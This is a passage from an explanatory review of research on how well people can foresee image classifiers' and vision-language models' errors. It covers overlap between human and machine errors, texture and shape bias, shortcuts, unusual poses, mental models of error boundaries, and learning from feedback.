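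People can sometimes predict a classifier's failures even when judging one image at a time, as Nartker and colleagues' participants did with photographs. But many of those photographs look odd enough to make a person doubt the classifier even when they can name the object themselves.

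## How differences between human and machine vision limit foresight

Classifiers also make errors on pictures that look ordinary, because they rely on features that people ignore or cannot see. People can therefore foresee more errors from their own impressions when they and classifiers tend to have trouble with the same images.

### Forecasting from one's own errors

Suppose a person labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, a model labels 800 correctly, and κ, which measures how far their errors coincide beyond chance, is 0.2. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 77% of the images. A κ of 0.2 raises this to 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.816, or 816 images.

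The number of shared errors follows from this. If the person and the model never failed on the same image, one or the other would fail on 250 images and both would be right on the remaining 750. Every shared error adds two images to that total: one on which both are wrong, and one more on which both are right. Therefore

816 = 750 + 2 × shared errors

and they share 33 errors. Someone who predicts failure only on the images they would mislabel themselves catches those 33 and misses the other 167. The table compares this with unrelated errors and with the greatest possible overlap:

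| Overlap | κ | Shared errors | Share of the model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 10 | 5% |
| The example | 0.2 | 33 | 17% |
| Every human error shared | 0.35 | 50 | 25% |

Even if the model shares all 50 of the person's errors, the person can use them to predict only a quarter of the model's errors. A real forecaster would catch fewer than the table shows, because people often don't notice their own mistakes.

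People can catch more of the model's errors if they also flag images that they would get right but find hard. In the example, the person wrongly flags only 17 of the model's 800 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 2%. This gives a d′ of about 1.05, slightly better than Person B's, so the low detection rate comes from a very strict criterion. If the person's sense of difficulty is graded as signal detection theory assumes, they could flag the 200 images that feel hardest and catch about 95 of the model's errors, with about 105 false alarms.

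Lowering the threshold helps only with errors that at least loosely match how hard people find the images, and many of the errors in Ho-Phuoc's experiment were on images that no student got wrong. If an image feels as easy to a person as those the model gets right, a lower threshold will not distinguish it from them.

### How often people and models fail together

Early measurements found very little overlap between people's errors and those of networks. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) compared ten people with convolutional networks on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Between two people, κ averaged 0.33. Between people and ResNet-50 it was 0.07, about the same as the 0.08 for AlexNet, a network from 2012. But κ between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, was 0.71. One network's errors were thus a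 much better guide to another's than a person's errors were. With a κ of 0.07, the forecaster in the example would catch about 18 errors, compared with 10 by chance.

Models trained on more images came closer to people on some tests. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred or noisy photographs. On five of the sets, where people were more accurate than the models, the more accurate models also made more human-like errors. This may be partly because their accuracy was closer to that of people. On the other 12 sets, where the best models beat people, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

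Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, later ran newer models on the same 17 sets. Three of them, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti, normally generate pictures from text. To classify a picture with Imagen or Stable Diffusion, the researchers added noise to it, had the model reconstruct it once for each possible label, and chose the label whose reconstruction was closest to the original. The table gives each model's accuracy, its κ with people, and its shape bias, which is how often it went by an object's shape when shape and texture conflicted:

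| Model | Accuracy | κ with people | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 0.21 | 21% |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 73% | 0.21 | 42% |
| ViT-22B, a much larger one | 80% | 0.26 | 87% |
| CLIP | 71% | 0.28 | 57% |
| Parti | 58% | 0.23 | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion | 69% | 0.26 | 93% |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 | 99% |

The rise from 0.21 to 0.31 is progress, but Jaini and colleagues still found a large gap between Imagen's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. Small differences within the table mean little, because when Klein and colleagues rechecked the 2021 results, every model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Some of the gap between people and machines also exists because unequal accuracies limit κ, and people are usually closer in accuracy to each other than to a model.

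In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped the 2021 images by how much each alteration reduced human accuracy. The vision-language models tested, CLIP and BLIP, made the most consistently human-like errors under both moderate and severe alteration. Convolutional networks did fairly well on moderately altered images, but their κ with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

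All these figures come from experiments in which people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. People with more time would make fewer errors, and so would have fewer to use in predicting a classifier's errors. None of the figures covers a current chat model.

### Texture and shape

The best-known difference between people and the older classifiers concerns texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or scales. Researchers measure it with pictures like that of a dog with the texture of a clock. They count the answers that match the shape and those that match the texture:

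shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People in these experiments had an average shape bias of 96%, with individuals between 92% and 99%. ResNet-50's was 21%.

People can easily see the mismatch in an image that has a dog's outline and a clock's texture. But in an ordinary photograph of a dog, the fur and the outline belong to the same animal, so a viewer cannot tell which of them the classifier is using. The viewer has no warning that the classifier may fail until something disturbs the texture but leaves the outline clear, and even then the picture may look easy to classify.

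This finding now applies mostly to older models. Imagen's shape bias is slightly above the human average, and ViT-22B's is not far below it. Training with text can also increase shape bias. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance moved image models markedly from texture towards shape on a set of small pictures in which the two conflicted.

The shape-bias measure leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, so a model can have a high shape bias and still be wrong about most of the pictures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows examples in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines from its source picture, so a "texture" answer may partly reflect shape.

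A human-like shape bias doesn't make a model's errors much easier to foresee. Parti has a shape bias of 92% and CLIP has one of 57%, yet CLIP has the higher κ with people. Jaini and colleagues also trained and tested a ResNet-50 on noisy images, which raised its shape bias from 21% to 78% but lowered its κ from 0.21 to 0.18. Its accuracy also fell, which may explain some of the drop in κ.

### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

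A shortcut is a feature that tends to accompany the right label in the training pictures but is not part of the object. Jaini and colleagues give the example of a cow, which a classifier may recognise on grass but not on a beach. A viewer who notices the unusual setting has reason to expect an error, as someone might have had on noticing the weathervane on the barn that ResNet-50 labelled "flagpole". Other shortcuts are patterns in the training collection, which the viewer has never seen.

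In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether shortcuts could explain why classifiers fail on the same images. If so, two different networks trained on the same pictures should share more errors than two copies of one network trained on different pictures. The researchers first compared ResNet-50 with the older VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet. On five sets of altered images, κ between the two ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. They then compared ResNet-50 with a copy trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, and κ ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. It was lower than for the first pair on all five sets, though only slightly on silhouettes (0.67 against 0.71).

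ResNet-50 also shared more errors with a vision transformer (0.41 to 0.68) than with BagNet-9, a network that can use only very small patches of an image (0.14 to 0.44). This fits the same explanation, because flexible networks can learn most shortcuts, including many that a restricted network can't. The experiment suggests that a forecaster would learn more from the training pictures than from the type of network, though neither can be determined from the image being classified. It doesn't identify the shortcuts.

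Some of the word-based shortcuts in vision-language models are easy to see. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapted the Stroop test, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour. Models including CLIP, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL overwhelmingly went by the word rather than the ink, much as people tend to. With more realistic pictures, such as a green "STOP" sign, CLIP followed whichever cue stood out more. A viewer can notice both the conflict and the more prominent cue, so projection works well here.

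People have more trouble judging the expectations a model has learned from text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested six models on pictures of things in unusual colours. On clear images, the models reported the colour shown only 64% to 79% of the time. Naming an object that has a typical colour lowered the probability of a correct report by 4 to 9 percentage points, which is too little to account for most of the errors. A person can see that the colour is unusual, but would probably not expect the models to get such a simple question wrong so often.

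### Unusual poses

People might expect errors on objects in unusual positions to be easier to foresee, because the objects look odd. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used 3D models to make pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated, without backgrounds. People and AI models chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

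With unlimited time, people were right about 98.9% of the rotated objects, and took about two seconds on average. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 99.6% on upright objects to 67.1% on rotated ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to machines, because some poses were chosen because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. But even on rotated objects that EfficientNet got right, the five classifiers averaged only 80.0%.

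Rotation is a useful sign that a classifier may fail, and people find rotated objects harder to recognize too. When they saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy was 90.2% on upright objects and 69.8% on rotated ones. But even at 40 milliseconds, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the rotated objects that EfficientNet had got right and those it had got wrong. The five classifiers scored 80.0% on the first group and 54.2% on the second. Someone who flagged every strange pose would therefore catch many errors, but would be unlikely to pick out which strange poses cause them.

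Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models from 2024, which differed enormously:

| Model | Accuracy on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |

Predicting that rotated objects would cause errors was reasonable for Claude 3 Opus but nearly always wrong for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both models were given the same pictures, so people could not have discovered this difference by looking at the pictures more carefully.

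### Grouping by appearance or by meaning

People also organise objects differently from image models. *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes research by Florian Mahner, Martin Hebart and colleagues that used about five million human judgments of 1,854 object images. In each trial, a person saw three objects, such as a guitar, an elephant and a chair, and chose the odd one out. The researchers obtained comparable judgments from neural networks and worked out which properties best explained each set of choices.

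People relied mainly on what the objects were and what they knew about them, while the networks relied more on visual properties such as shape and colour. Some of the properties the networks used looked at first like ones people use. One that seemed to stand for animals left out many animals and included many images of other things.

The researchers measured judgments of similarity, not classification errors, so the consequences for forecasting are an inference. Someone who thinks in terms of meaning might expect a classifier to confuse one animal with another, but overlook that it could confuse an animal with a household object of the same colour and outline. A person who looked for that resemblance could see it. It is harder to see which animals are missing from the network's representation of animals, because a missing animal may look as much like an animal as any other.

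### Current vision-language models

Newer models avoid many of the obvious errors that older models made when describing pictures. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 200 images, half of them film scenes with complicated social behaviour. The four older models' descriptions of the film scenes were much less accurate than even the worst-ranked human descriptions. The five newer models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, produced descriptions about as accurate as the best-ranked human ones and hardly ever missed, misidentified or invented objects.

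The newer models still sometimes depended on different parts of an image than people did. The researchers found this by covering about a third of each image, in three different positions, and measuring how much the descriptions changed. A viewer cannot see this difference, because the model's description of the whole image may be as good as a person's. The difference could matter when something blocks a part of the image that the model relies on and people don't.

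Models do much worse than people when they have to work out what a picture implies. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 522 questions about images and short videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People answered 93.1% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6% correctly. The questions did not ask for image labels, and the researchers excluded any that a close-up of the relevant area would have settled. They still traced 53% of the models' failures to perception, including misjudged sizes and misidentified objects, and only 5% to faulty reasoning.

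The people in this study also reported their confidence, so the limit in the worked example can be checked directly. They were unsure about 63 of the 522 questions, while GPT-6 Astra failed on about 242. Even if it had failed on all 63, using people's uncertainty to predict its failures would have caught only 26% of them. At least 179 failures were on questions that people answered with confidence, though a finer scale of confidence might have helped predict some of these.

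When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. But there were also large differences between models. On questions about whether something was within reach, GPT-6 Astra scored 22% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, although GPT-6 Astra did better overall. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 27 such questions, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, watching one model answer these questions would not have helped a person much in predicting how the other would do.

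*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found a similar mixture in models that list the objects in an image. A model that processed the same image repeatedly tended to make the same errors about the same objects, and a second model shared only part of that tendency. Settings also mattered. On 20 screenshots, GPT-6.1 made about 19 more errors per screen at its default reasoning setting, mostly by listing things that weren't there. Such recurring errors are predictable in principle, but a forecaster needs to know the model and its settings as well as the picture.

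Some errors come from gaps in a model's knowledge. In one example from *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026), a model mistook the Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City in Beijing. In another, a model recognised a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, but answered that it came from the east coast of North America. Both photographs are clear. A visitor who did not know the palace might suspect that the model would misidentify it, but someone from Shenyang would see nothing difficult about the photograph. Vo and colleagues could partly predict recognition failures from the internal activity of four smaller models before the models answered, so the models contain some of the evidence that a person lacks.

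### Errors that follow a visible resemblance

A more hopeful view is that machines make many of their errors because one thing looks like another, and that people can see the resemblance too. The main evidence for this is Zhou and Firestone's finding that participants often picked AlexNet's label for a meaningless pattern.

The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues gives this view some support. Besides κ, they measured how often two observers who both mislabeled an image gave it the same wrong label. On moderately altered images, several models agreed with people almost as often as two people agreed with each other. The alterations apparently created what the researchers call false leads, which drew people and machines to the same wrong answer. Jaini and colleagues found another similarity. When they asked text-to-image models to reconstruct the well-known drawing that people can see as either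 a duck or a rabbit, the models produced a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, as people see it.

False leads are most useful for predicting a model's wrong label when the person has been misled too. In the worked example, the person is also wrong on 33 of the 200 images the model gets wrong. The person sees the correct answer on the other 167, and agreement with the model on the shared errors is no evidence that they would notice what misled it on the rest. Even when both are wrong, their labels may differ. Xu and colleagues found that people and models often failed on the same very low-contrast pictures but rarely gave the same wrong answer.

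A resemblance is also much easier to see after an error than before it. All five classifiers in the study by Ollikka and colleagues labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", and the researchers suspect that its thin legs were responsible. To predict the error, a person would have had to pick out the legs from all the parts of the stretcher that look a little like something else.

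## What people believe about where an AI system errs

General beliefs about where a classifier errs can help a person anticipate a mistake on a picture that looks easy. For example, it is hard to tell from a photograph of a stretcher that a classifier will label it "matchstick". Someone who had used the classifier for a week might still expect an error, because it had often mislabelled objects in strange poses.

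A person's mental model of an AI system is the set of working beliefs they use to predict how it will behave. It is useful only if it matches the system's error boundary, the division between inputs the system handles correctly and inputs it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) treat the error boundary as a function that takes an input and the system's answer and returns "true" if the answer is correct. The mental model is a similar function, but it can use only the features that the person can see. Where the two functions give different results, the person either trusts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

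### Simple and reliable boundaries

Bansal and colleagues studied whether an error boundary is easier to learn when it is parsimonious and non-stochastic. The simpler a boundary is to describe, the more parsimonious it is. A street camera's classifier that fails at night has a parsimonious boundary, because the description has only one condition. A medical system that errs on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure has a more complicated one. Stochasticity is how far the system departs from the description. The camera's boundary is non-stochastic if it fails on every night picture and no others, and stochastic if it fails on only some night pictures.

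The researchers tested both properties with a game, hiring 25 online workers for each condition. Workers watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective. A simulated AI system called Marvin recommended an answer. Workers could accept it, which earned them 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The rule for defects was random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves. They could make money only by learning from feedback which objects Marvin got wrong.

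One worker faced a version of Marvin that erred on all small circles. The worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the worker realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

Workers earned less when the boundary had two parts, such as "red and square, or small and circle", than when it had one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. To test stochasticity, Bansal and colleagues varied how often Marvin erred on objects that fitted the description and on other objects. The third column below follows from the payments:

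| Errors on objects that fit | Errors on other objects | Average gain from accepting on other objects | Workers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved over time |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved over time |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved, but many distrusted correct answers |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Stayed close to 50% correct |

Workers hardly improved when Marvin made errors on both sides of the boundary, perhaps partly because they had little to gain. Even a worker who knew the boundary would have earned an average of only 1 cent by accepting Marvin's answer on an object outside it, so workers lost little by pressing "compute" every time.

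The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless responses, which left about 19 workers in each condition. Some of the discarded workers may have been trying but failing to learn, so the results probably make learning look easier than it was.

### The boundaries of real classifiers

Real image classifiers have much less tidy error boundaries than Marvin. One could summarize the five classifiers that Ollikka and colleagues tested as failing on strange poses, but they classified two thirds of the rotated objects correctly. Nobody has described what separates the poses that cause errors from those that don't.

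A standard classifier normally gives the same answer each time it processes the same picture, so its errors are not random, but they look random to people who cannot see the features that matter. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch, in which inputs that differ for the model look the same to a person.

The description "fails on pictures that people find hard" is even less reliable. Ho-Phuoc's best network mislabelled fewer than one in ten of the images that at least one student got wrong. Under Marvin's payments, accepting an answer is worthwhile whenever it has a less than 20% chance of being wrong, so someone who had correctly learned this boundary would still do best to accept the network's answer on every image.

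Some real systems have weaknesses that people can name. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, tested people's beliefs about a working vision model that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. It combined a neural network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with a second program that cleaned up the network's labels. The model detected carrots well but pineapples poorly. The 110 students in the analysis used it to check whether kitchen staff followed rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards.

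The students then looked at 12 video frames and predicted whether the model would match each one to a given search. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Knowing that a model is bad at detecting pineapples helps only a little in predicting which frames it will get wrong, because it may still detect some pineapples and may fail on a frame for other reasons.

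People can have trouble applying a description of a system's errors. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), a study of text models, teaching people about failure patterns improved their ability to anticipate errors on questions from 10 subjects but worsened it on questions from 4. The researchers suggest that it is hard to tell whether a question matches a described failure.

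### Expecting one general ability

People also have beliefs about an AI system before they see any of its errors. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured these beliefs with trivia questions rather than images. They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person.

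A third of the participants never learned any of the actual scores. On average, they expected the AI to answer 3.0 more of the 12 questions correctly than they did themselves, while those judging another person expected a difference of 0.8.

The other participants saw both actual scores after each set. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. The researchers had chosen AI systems and people with similar accuracy on each topic, but after 16 sets, participants still rated the high-scoring AI systems about 0.6 points above their human counterparts and the low-scoring systems about 0.2 points above theirs.

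To find out how people thought about different topics, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method for analysing test results. It treats success as depending on

ability − difficulty

In a school test, item response theory estimates pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulty from the pupils' answers. The more a pupil's ability exceeds a question's difficulty, the greater the chance of a correct answer. Kelly and colleagues applied this method to what participants believed about an AI or another person. On questions about cities, participants judging a high-scoring person put that person's ability 0.79 units above their own, which raised the perceived chance of a correct answer by 16 percentage points. For a high-scoring AI, the gap was 1.72 units, which raised the perceived chance by 27 percentage points.

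Participants noticed strengths and weaknesses, since a model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than a model with one overall ability. But they expected an AI's abilities to vary less across topics than a person's. After the first round of feedback on the low-scoring AI systems, they lowered their estimates by a similar amount for all four topics, even though they had been underestimating the systems on mathematics and video games.

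*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues say their findings still need testing on image classification. If people do expect vision models to be equally good at everything, they will often be wrong. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far worse on Guo, Gu and colleagues' questions about reach than on their full set of questions.

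People can expect a classifier to give the same answer they would to a clear picture and still believe that it is generally more capable than they are. So the results don't necessarily conflict with belief projection, even though participants relied less on their sense of their own performance when estimating the AI's performance than when estimating another person's.

### First impressions

The order in which people see a system's successes and errors can affect how accurate they think it is. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, with labels that supposedly came from an image classifier. An entomologist had written the labels, 19 of them correct and 21 deliberately wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

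Among the 55 participants who had studied entomology, those who saw the correct labels first gave higher estimates of the classifier's accuracy than those who saw the errors first. Only 8 of the 27 who saw the errors first said their trust had risen as the labels improved. One noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous". The 56 novices overestimated the accuracy whichever order they saw, probably because they could not recognise many of the errors.

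The order of tasks mattered in the cooking-video experiment, which used a real vision model. Students who began with tasks that exposed the model's weaknesses later underestimated its accuracy on the things it detected well. Those who began with its strengths judged those strengths more accurately but made more mistakes checking the kitchen rules, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to relying on the model too much. The order made no significant difference to how well students judged the weaknesses.

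Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, found much weaker effects in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face, and they either confirmed the box or moved it. The classifier was fictitious, and the researchers had placed the boxes. In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes were correct overall. For some participants, the share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, and for others it fell from 80% to 40%.

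Afterwards, the groups gave almost identical ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness, averaging 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale. The clearest effect of order was that people who saw more errors early agreed slightly less with misplaced boxes on difficult images. The two studies with simulated classifiers may have found different results because Nourani and colleagues completely separated the correct and wrong labels, while Pesenti and colleagues mixed them throughout. A long run of errors at the start probably does more damage than a somewhat higher error rate.

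*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after errors on tasks described as easy than after errors on difficult ones. This reaction can mislead people about image classifiers, because even a very accurate classifier, such as Ho-Phuoc's best network, can make many of its errors on images that people find easy.

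### When the model changes

An update can invalidate the error boundary a user has learned, even if it makes the system more accurate. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 pictures, and a user knows exactly which ones. Under Marvin's payments, the user accepts those 900 answers and earns $36. An update then corrects 60 of the old errors but introduces 30 new ones, so the classifier is now right on 930 pictures. If the user keeps accepting answers on the same 900 pictures, 870 will be right and 30 wrong, and the earnings will fall to $30. The user will also gain nothing from the 60 corrections while still overriding the classifier on those pictures. The user could earn $37.20, but only after learning the new boundary.

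*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) used simulated updates to test what happens when a system's errors change after people have learned to anticipate them. Participants first learned where the system erred, for example on blue squares. A compatible update introduced no new kinds of error, so the system might then err only on small blue squares. An incompatible update introduced errors on objects that the system had previously handled correctly. Compatible updates improved the joint performance of the person and the system. Incompatible updates made the system more accurate but reduced joint performance, which later stabilised.

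Developers can train a new version of a system to avoid errors that the old version didn't make, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) report in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that adapting training to individual users improved this trade-off by about 20% on average, and by much more for some users.

People may also discard their old expectations when they know that a system has changed. In Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment, three groups first worked with a classifier that placed 40%, 60% or 80% of its boxes correctly around faces, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that the model had been updated and gave them all the same new set of boxes, 60% of which were correct. The groups agreed with the new boxes at almost the same rate, 61% to 63%. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants may have reset their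 expectations. But participants could often see whether a box surrounded the face, so they may have judged each one without relying on beliefs about the classifier.

Beliefs about a system's overall ability also affect how much effort people put into their own work. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), a mathematical analysis without participants, people who overestimate an AI system put too little effort into each task. Over some range of improvement in the system, the loss from too little effort can outweigh the benefit of greater capability.

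None of these studies tested how accurate people's beliefs about errors remain after developers update a real image classifier. That probably depends on what the developers change. The retrained networks in the study by Meding and colleagues kept failing on the same images, so much of what a user had learned might still apply after retraining on the same training images. Less of it would probably apply if the developers changed the training images, as Geirhos and colleagues did with ResNet-50.

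## Whether practice and feedback improve predictions

Bos, Glasgow and colleagues (2019), in *Mental models of AI-based systems*, tested how much practice with feedback helps people predict when a classifier will err. Participants predicted whether the classifier would label each image correctly and then learned the result. Their predictions were 69% correct at the start and only 73% correct after 137 trials.

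Bos and colleagues described an "effective anthropomorphism", in which people assume that a machine thinks as they do. This assumption may have helped participants at first but held back further learning. According to Glasgow and colleagues, whose team included two of the same researchers, participants in the earlier study tended to assume that the classifier sees in some of the ways they do. Someone who assumes this will look for the cause of an error among things that mislead people, such as an awkward angle, and may never find it if the classifier relied on something else.

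### Sixty photographs with feedback

In the later baseball experiment, Glasgow and colleagues showed 149 people three blocks of 20 photographs, with feedback after each prediction. The classifier was normally right more than 90% of the time, but the researchers chose photographs so that it made six errors in each block, three where it mistook another sport for baseball and three where it failed to recognise baseball.

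One group saw only the photographs. From the second block onwards, the other group also saw each photograph's four nearest "neighbours". To find these, the researchers took the list of 4,096 numbers into which the classifier's network turns a photograph, and used a program to place all 9,023 photographs in their collection on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The table gives the average number of correct predictions out of 20:

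| Block | Photographs only | Neighbours from block 2 | Always predicting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 14 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 14 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 14 |

With feedback alone, people never did as well as someone who always predicted success. Their improvement after the first block may not have come from learning. The researchers varied the order of the second and third blocks but always used the same photographs in the first block, so those photographs may have been harder. The group's average fell between the second and third blocks, where the order was balanced.

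Seeing the neighbours clearly helped, although even in the last block the group that saw them beat the simple rule by only 0.3 photographs. People seem to have treated the neighbours as votes. They gained most on photographs whose neighbours mainly belonged to the category the classifier chose, and did worse than the other group when the neighbours mainly belonged to other categories. Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at labelling the photographs themselves.

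It is unclear whether the neighbours taught people anything lasting about the classifier. Finding a photograph's neighbours requires running it through the classifier's network, so the neighbours give forecasters a hint about the answer that they would not normally have. Judging photographs without neighbours again would have shown whether people could still predict better, but the group never did this.

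Participants' comments, written before they saw the classifier's answer, suggest that they noticed something about the misleading photographs. When a photograph showed another sport, they commented 70% of the time if the classifier would call it baseball and 53% of the time if it would correctly reject it. Some of the more successful participants changed their ideas as they went along. One had expected bats and gloves to matter but decided that the field and uniforms mattered more. A less successful participant wrote that "the only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion".

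### Practising with a single question

Feedback helped much more in an experiment on visual question answering, in which a system answers a question about a picture. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) and *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) describe the experiment. The system, built in 2016, chose each answer from a fixed list of 1,000, so it was essentially an image classifier with a question as an extra input.

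The researchers first had 88 people without practice judge whether the system would succeed on 1,000 pairs of pictures and questions. They predicted success 75.5% of the time, but the system succeeded on only 61.5% of the pairs. They were especially optimistic about counting, which such systems did badly. The published averages imply a detection rate of about 30% and a false alarm rate of about 21%, which gives a d′ of only 0.27. The criterion c was about 0.66, so these people were reluctant to predict failure, much like those in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

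In the practice experiment, each person saw 100 pictures with one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?" Some people received feedback on each of the first 50 pictures and could look back at earlier results. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test. Separate groups predicted either whether the system would be right or exactly what it would answer:

| Task | Simple rule | Without feedback | After feedback |
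|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the answer is right | 58.3% (always predict success) | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| Predict the exact answer | 31.4% (most common answer to each question) | 21.3% | 51.1% |

These are large gains from 50 pictures, but the groups were small. The 2017 paper reports 28 participants, seven for each of the four combinations of task and feedback. Adding explanations, including saliency maps, brought no significant further improvement.

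Some of the 13-point gain in failure prediction may have come from people learning how often the system failed on their question, without learning which pictures it failed on. If the system were right on 85% of the pictures for three of the seven questions and 38% for the other four, always predicting success would score 58%, but predicting the more common result for each question would average 72%. The researchers also trained a neural network on about 81,000 examples to predict the system's failures from the picture and question. It scored only 65% on the same test, although it should have been able to learn how often the system failed on each question, which suggests that learning these rates explains only part of people's gain.

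People's predictions of the system's exact answers are clearer evidence that they learned about individual pictures, because these predictions were much more accurate than always guessing the most common answer to each question. People learned, for example, that the system nearly always answered "no" to "Is it raining?" and answered "What time is it?" with words such as "daytime". They also noticed that it estimated the number of people from the general look of a scene.

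However, this task was easier in one important way than predicting how a classifier will mislabel a recognisable object. The researchers paired questions with random pictures, and earlier research suggests that about four fifths of such pairs make no sense, such as a question about an umbrella paired with a picture that doesn't contain one. Those pairs had no correct answer that people might have predicted instead of the system's.

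The researchers also tried to make patterns in the system's answers easier to see by grouping 4 to 16 pictures that had received the same answer. During practice, people correctly guessed the answer for 68.7% of these groups, compared with 49.3% for people who practised on single pictures. But when both were tested on single pictures, those who had practised on groups scored 41.6%, and those who had practised on single pictures scored 51.1%. Grouping the pictures showed what they had in common, but seems to have given people less practice in recognising it in a single picture.

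### Why feedback teaches slowly

An accurate classifier gives people few errors to learn from. If it is right 95% of the time, it will make about seven errors in 137 trials. Participants in Glasgow and colleagues' study saw 18 errors in 60 trials only because the researchers had selected the photographs. The system in the question-answering experiment was wrong even more often, which probably helped people learn about it.

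People also learn different things from errors with different causes. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of images, and strange poses cause one tenth of those errors. A person would need to see about 500 images to encounter five errors caused by strange poses, mixed in with 45 errors from other causes and 450 correct answers. The person would have to notice that those five errors, perhaps seen weeks apart, had the same cause, and also remember whether the classifier had handled similar poses correctly.

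Feedback usually shows the classifier's answer but not the reason for it. If a classifier labels a photograph of a footballer "baseball", it may have relied on the grass, the crowd, the uniform or the player's stance. To find out which, a person would need photographs that differ in only one of these features, but participants could not choose what they saw. Glasgow and colleagues acknowledge that their task was too short for people to test many hypotheses. Even in Bansal and colleagues' simulated game, where objects had only a few visible features, one worker blamed the wrong feature at first.

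A classifier's correct answers can also mislead people. If it recognises dogs by their fur, every success will seem to confirm that it recognises the whole animal.

Researchers can reduce these difficulties by finding errors of the same kind in advance and showing them together. They can also tell people what the errors have in common, instead of leaving them to work it out from a list of right and wrong answers.

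### Teaching by examples and rules

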